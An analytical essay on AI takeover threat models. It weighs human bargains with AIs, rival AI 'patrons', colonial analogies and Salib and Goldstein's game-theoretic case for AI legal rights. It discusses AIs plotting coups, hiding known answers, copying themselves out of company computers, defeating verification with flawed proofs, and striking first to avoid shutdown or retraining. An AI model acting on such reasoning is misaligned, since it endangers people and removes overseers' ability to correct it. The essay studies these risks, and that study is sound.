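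The size of the offer matters less if the AI doubts that it will receive it. Suppose three AIs plan to split the total equally, and their plot has a 90 per cent chance of success and leaves them with nothing if it fails. Each can expect 30 per cent of the total on average. An offer of 80 per cent is better if the AI sees more than a 37.5 per cent chance of receiving it. An offer of 10 per cent is worse even if the AI is certain to receive it, at least for an AI that values a share in proportion to its size.

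Davidson pointed out that some AIs might instead have diminishing returns, valuing each extra unit of resources less than the one before. An AI that wanted only enough computing power for one large project would gain nothing from owning a galaxy, and it might prefer a small, safe amount of resources to a share of what a risky coup might gain. Finnveden agreed, but he had been talking about AIs that wanted as much as they could get.

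He thought humanity was unlikely to credibly offer those AIs a large share of all future resources. Even if such an offer would prevent a takeover, he put the chance that humans would make it at less than half. He also said that any argument for hope that relied on such an offer should admit that giving up so much would be a significant loss. It would be a loss for anyone who cares about how much of the universe humans eventually use. But people who mainly wanted to survive and govern themselves would still have far more than humanity has today, even with only a fifth of the total.

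Davidson replied that a few people could make an offer without waiting for all of humanity to agree. But they could not give an AI legal rights that later governments were unlikely to take away, as Finnveden noted, or weapons that would let it punish a broken promise. They would probably need a government's support. Without that support, they might be able to satisfy only an AI with modest wants, perhaps by paying it a large sum in bitcoin.

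Kokotajlo asked Davidson to write a five-page scenario showing how a deal would save humanity, and Finnveden said such a story might make the idea seem more likely to him. The request was reasonable because the thread never settled who would make the offer or how the AI would receive what it was promised.

### Could humans tell which AI to trust?

Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that ordinary humans could not make a genuine deal with a superintelligence because they could neither enforce it nor check that it was real, so the AI would betray them once they stopped being useful. If humans asked for tools to verify its promises, it would supply tools that did not work. Even a mathematical proof would not help, because the AI could exploit errors in the software that checked the proof or in how people understood the proof.

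A rival AI might point out the trick, but humans would have to decide whether to believe it. Finnveden thought that beyond some level of AI capability, humans would probably be unable to judge which factions were misaligned, or which technical plans would leave humans in charge. Davidson asked him about debate, a method in which AIs argue against each other so that people can judge the answer. Finnveden expected it to fail, mainly because an AI may know things that humans cannot check. He also thought that AIs could make an argument too complicated for anyone to find the mistake.

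Davidson still thought some evidence might be simple enough for people to understand. An informer might show that another AI had tried to copy itself out of its company's computers, or had known the right answer to a question and hidden it. A careful conspirator would avoid leaving such evidence, but that would limit how it could plot.

Elsewhere in the thread, Davidson proposed that a company test its AI by asking it for the fifty most promising defensive technologies and asking human experts for a separate list. If the AI had left out an excellent idea that the experts included, people should be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that this would lead to action, because the company's employees would disagree about whether the AI was dangerous or merely had different priorities. Finnveden answered that employees who all agreed could put a good deal of pressure on their AI. Kokotajlo accepted this.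 He had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI and had only a few worried staff.

Colonised peoples also had to choose patrons on poor evidence. Aung San accepted help from Japan and later turned against it. He could see how Japanese troops behaved in Burma, and he still had an army when he changed his mind. Humans who misjudged an AI patron, however, might not find out until they could no longer fight back.

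### What would a patron gain?

An AI that cared about people might help them without asking for anything in return. Any other patron would want something, and much of what colonised peoples could offer their patrons might be worth little to an AI.

| What subject peoples could offer | Colonial example | What humans might offer an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The land beside the Suez Canal | Land, power stations and data centres that humans still owned |
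| Labour | Javanese workers under Japan | Work that would otherwise use scarce computing power |
| Soldiers | Britain's Indian Army | Perhaps sabotage in places a rival controlled |
| Bases | The American radio station at Asmara | Sites for computers beyond a rival's reach |
| Votes | New African members of the United Nations | Legal ownership and recognition, where human courts and governments still mattered |

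Labour and soldiers would lose the most value. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues, much as Kulveit and colleagues do, that with capable AI and humanoid robots, a country's production and military power would no longer depend on the size of its population. Carvalho is writing about human elites and presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. An AI ruler could be in the same position, and so could the rival AI that humans hoped would rescue them.

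Conquerors have often spared the people they defeated so they could tax them and make them work. On a pessimistic view common in these debates, a victorious AI would soon have no economic use for humans. Its values would also probably differ from people's more than any two human groups' values differ from each other, so it would have less reason for sympathy. If this is right, humans could offer a patron only what they still owned or knew, and they would have nothing left to bargain with once the patron had it.

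Human votes and laws might keep some value for longer, but only while other powers respected them. The new African states could help Algeria because France and the United States cared about UN General Assembly resolutions. An AI that owned property under human law would have a similar reason to want a human government's approval. It would lose that reason after a takeover in which its rivals stopped obeying human courts.

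### The case for trade and legal rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more hopeful about what humans could offer. Their article concerns AIs of roughly human ability, strong enough to have some chance of defeating humanity but not certain of winning. Under present law such an AI would be its company's property. The company could shut it down or retrain it whenever its goals turned out to be wrong, so the AI would have reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent this with illustrative numbers:

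| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and receive 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. A treaty would not solve the problem, because a successful attack would leave no court in which to sue the winner.

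However, courts can enforce small bargains. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, every exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. War would end this trade, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace.

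This result depends on how much the parties value the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their calculations and say that including it would generally only increase the number of exchanges needed. But if an AI values each year's gains 5 per cent less than those of the year before, an endless series of equal yearly gains is worth only twenty times the first. Trade must then bring the AI more than 250 a year, which takes at least 84 exchanges, to be better than an attack. With less trade than that, attacking is better however long the trade would last. Even with enough trade, a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing, so the model allows lasting peace but doesn't guarantee it.

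Humans would also need to have something worth buying. They own the computers now, but an AI could eventually buy all the resources it wanted from them. After that, peace would depend on the value of human work. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even if AIs became better than people at every task, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour but charges $300. The lawyer should hire the accountant, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

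An AI might hire people to maintain its computers for the same reason, if its own computing time was too valuable to use on the job. An AI that was short of chips could save them by using human workers, since people do not need AI chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI that was short of energy would do better to take the world's power supply and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail in that case.

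Carvalho also warns that competition with AI might discourage people from learning new skills, which would make them less productive than they are today. Machines could then need less energy than people even for the jobs in which humans had a comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein suggest, more speculatively, that AIs trained on human writing might simply like having people do certain tasks.

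Salib and Goldstein's evidence that trade discourages violence comes from relations between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Colonial history is less encouraging, because India was the best customer of Britain's most important industry, and this gave Britain a reason to rule India as well as to trade with it. Salib and Goldstein could answer that Indians did not have equal rights against their rulers. But then the weaker side's safety depends on the stronger side continuing to respect those rights, even when it would gain more by taking what it wants than by trading for it.

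The model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another, so it cannot show whether one AI would protect humans from a rival AI. An AI that earned a lot from trade with human customers and workers would lose money if a rival killed or captured them, so it might defend them. But it might also decide that a share of the rival's gains was worth more.

### The danger of being fought over

A patron that tried to rescue humans could start a war that killed them. People need clean air, crops and hospitals, which AI systems can do without. People and AI systems both need electricity, so an AI that attacked its rival's power stations might also cut off power to people nearby. Buterin doubted that a biological attack would kill everyone, but thought an AI war fought with such weapons would still be extremely dangerous. Kokotajlo said he could imagine a messy war instead of the quick extermination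 in his scenario. More people might survive such a war, but surviving would not put them back in charge.

A war between rival AIs could harm even humans who took no side. During Vietnam's famine of 1944 and 1945, Allied bombing meant to weaken Japan also kept rice from the starving north. Humans who did take a side would face more danger, because the opposing AI might kill them and the AI they helped might then make peace without them. When Iran settled its own dispute with Iraq in 1975, Iraqi Kurds had to face Baghdad's army without Iranian supplies.

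Rivalry among AIs would be safer for humans while humans still controlled most weapons and computers. AIs that competed for customers or influence might expose one another's plans, and people would have time to respond. After a takeover, the same rivals could help only by using armed force, and humans would have no say in how they used it.

### Bargains made before power is lost

Most of the offers that Davidson and Salib and Goldstein say humans could make are possible only while humans are in charge. Humans can promise an informer legal protection because they run the courts, and they can sell computing time because they own the computers. After losing both, they could ask a rival AI for help, but they would have to persuade it that they could reward it later.

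An early bargain can still fail when the stronger party no longer needs the weaker one. In 1915 and 1916 Britain promised Hussein, the ruler of Mecca, to support Arab independence within limits the two sides later disputed. In return he led a revolt against the Ottoman Empire. Britain also secretly agreed with France to divide much of the region into areas of control and influence. After the war it accepted French rule in Syria because it needed France more than it needed the Arabs. Britain's wartime promises to India lasted better because the Indian National Congress could still make the country very hard to govern.

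Humans would be better off if they made their bargains early and kept some way to punish a patron that broke them. But they would have less reason to be generous while they felt safe, and AI companies would not want to give up part of what their systems earned. AIs might also doubt that humans would keep their word once the danger had passed. Salib and Goldstein raise this objection to a simple legal right not to be shut down, because it would burden humans and bring them no continuing benefit.

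They also mention a threat that would not depend on courts. Humans could build a "dead hand" that would destroy resources the AIs valued if the AIs seized power. It would resemble the Russian system said to be able to launch nuclear missiles after the country's leaders are dead. This might keep peaceful trade more attractive than conquest for longer. But a capable AI might disable it first, and a false alarm could destroy things that people needed too.
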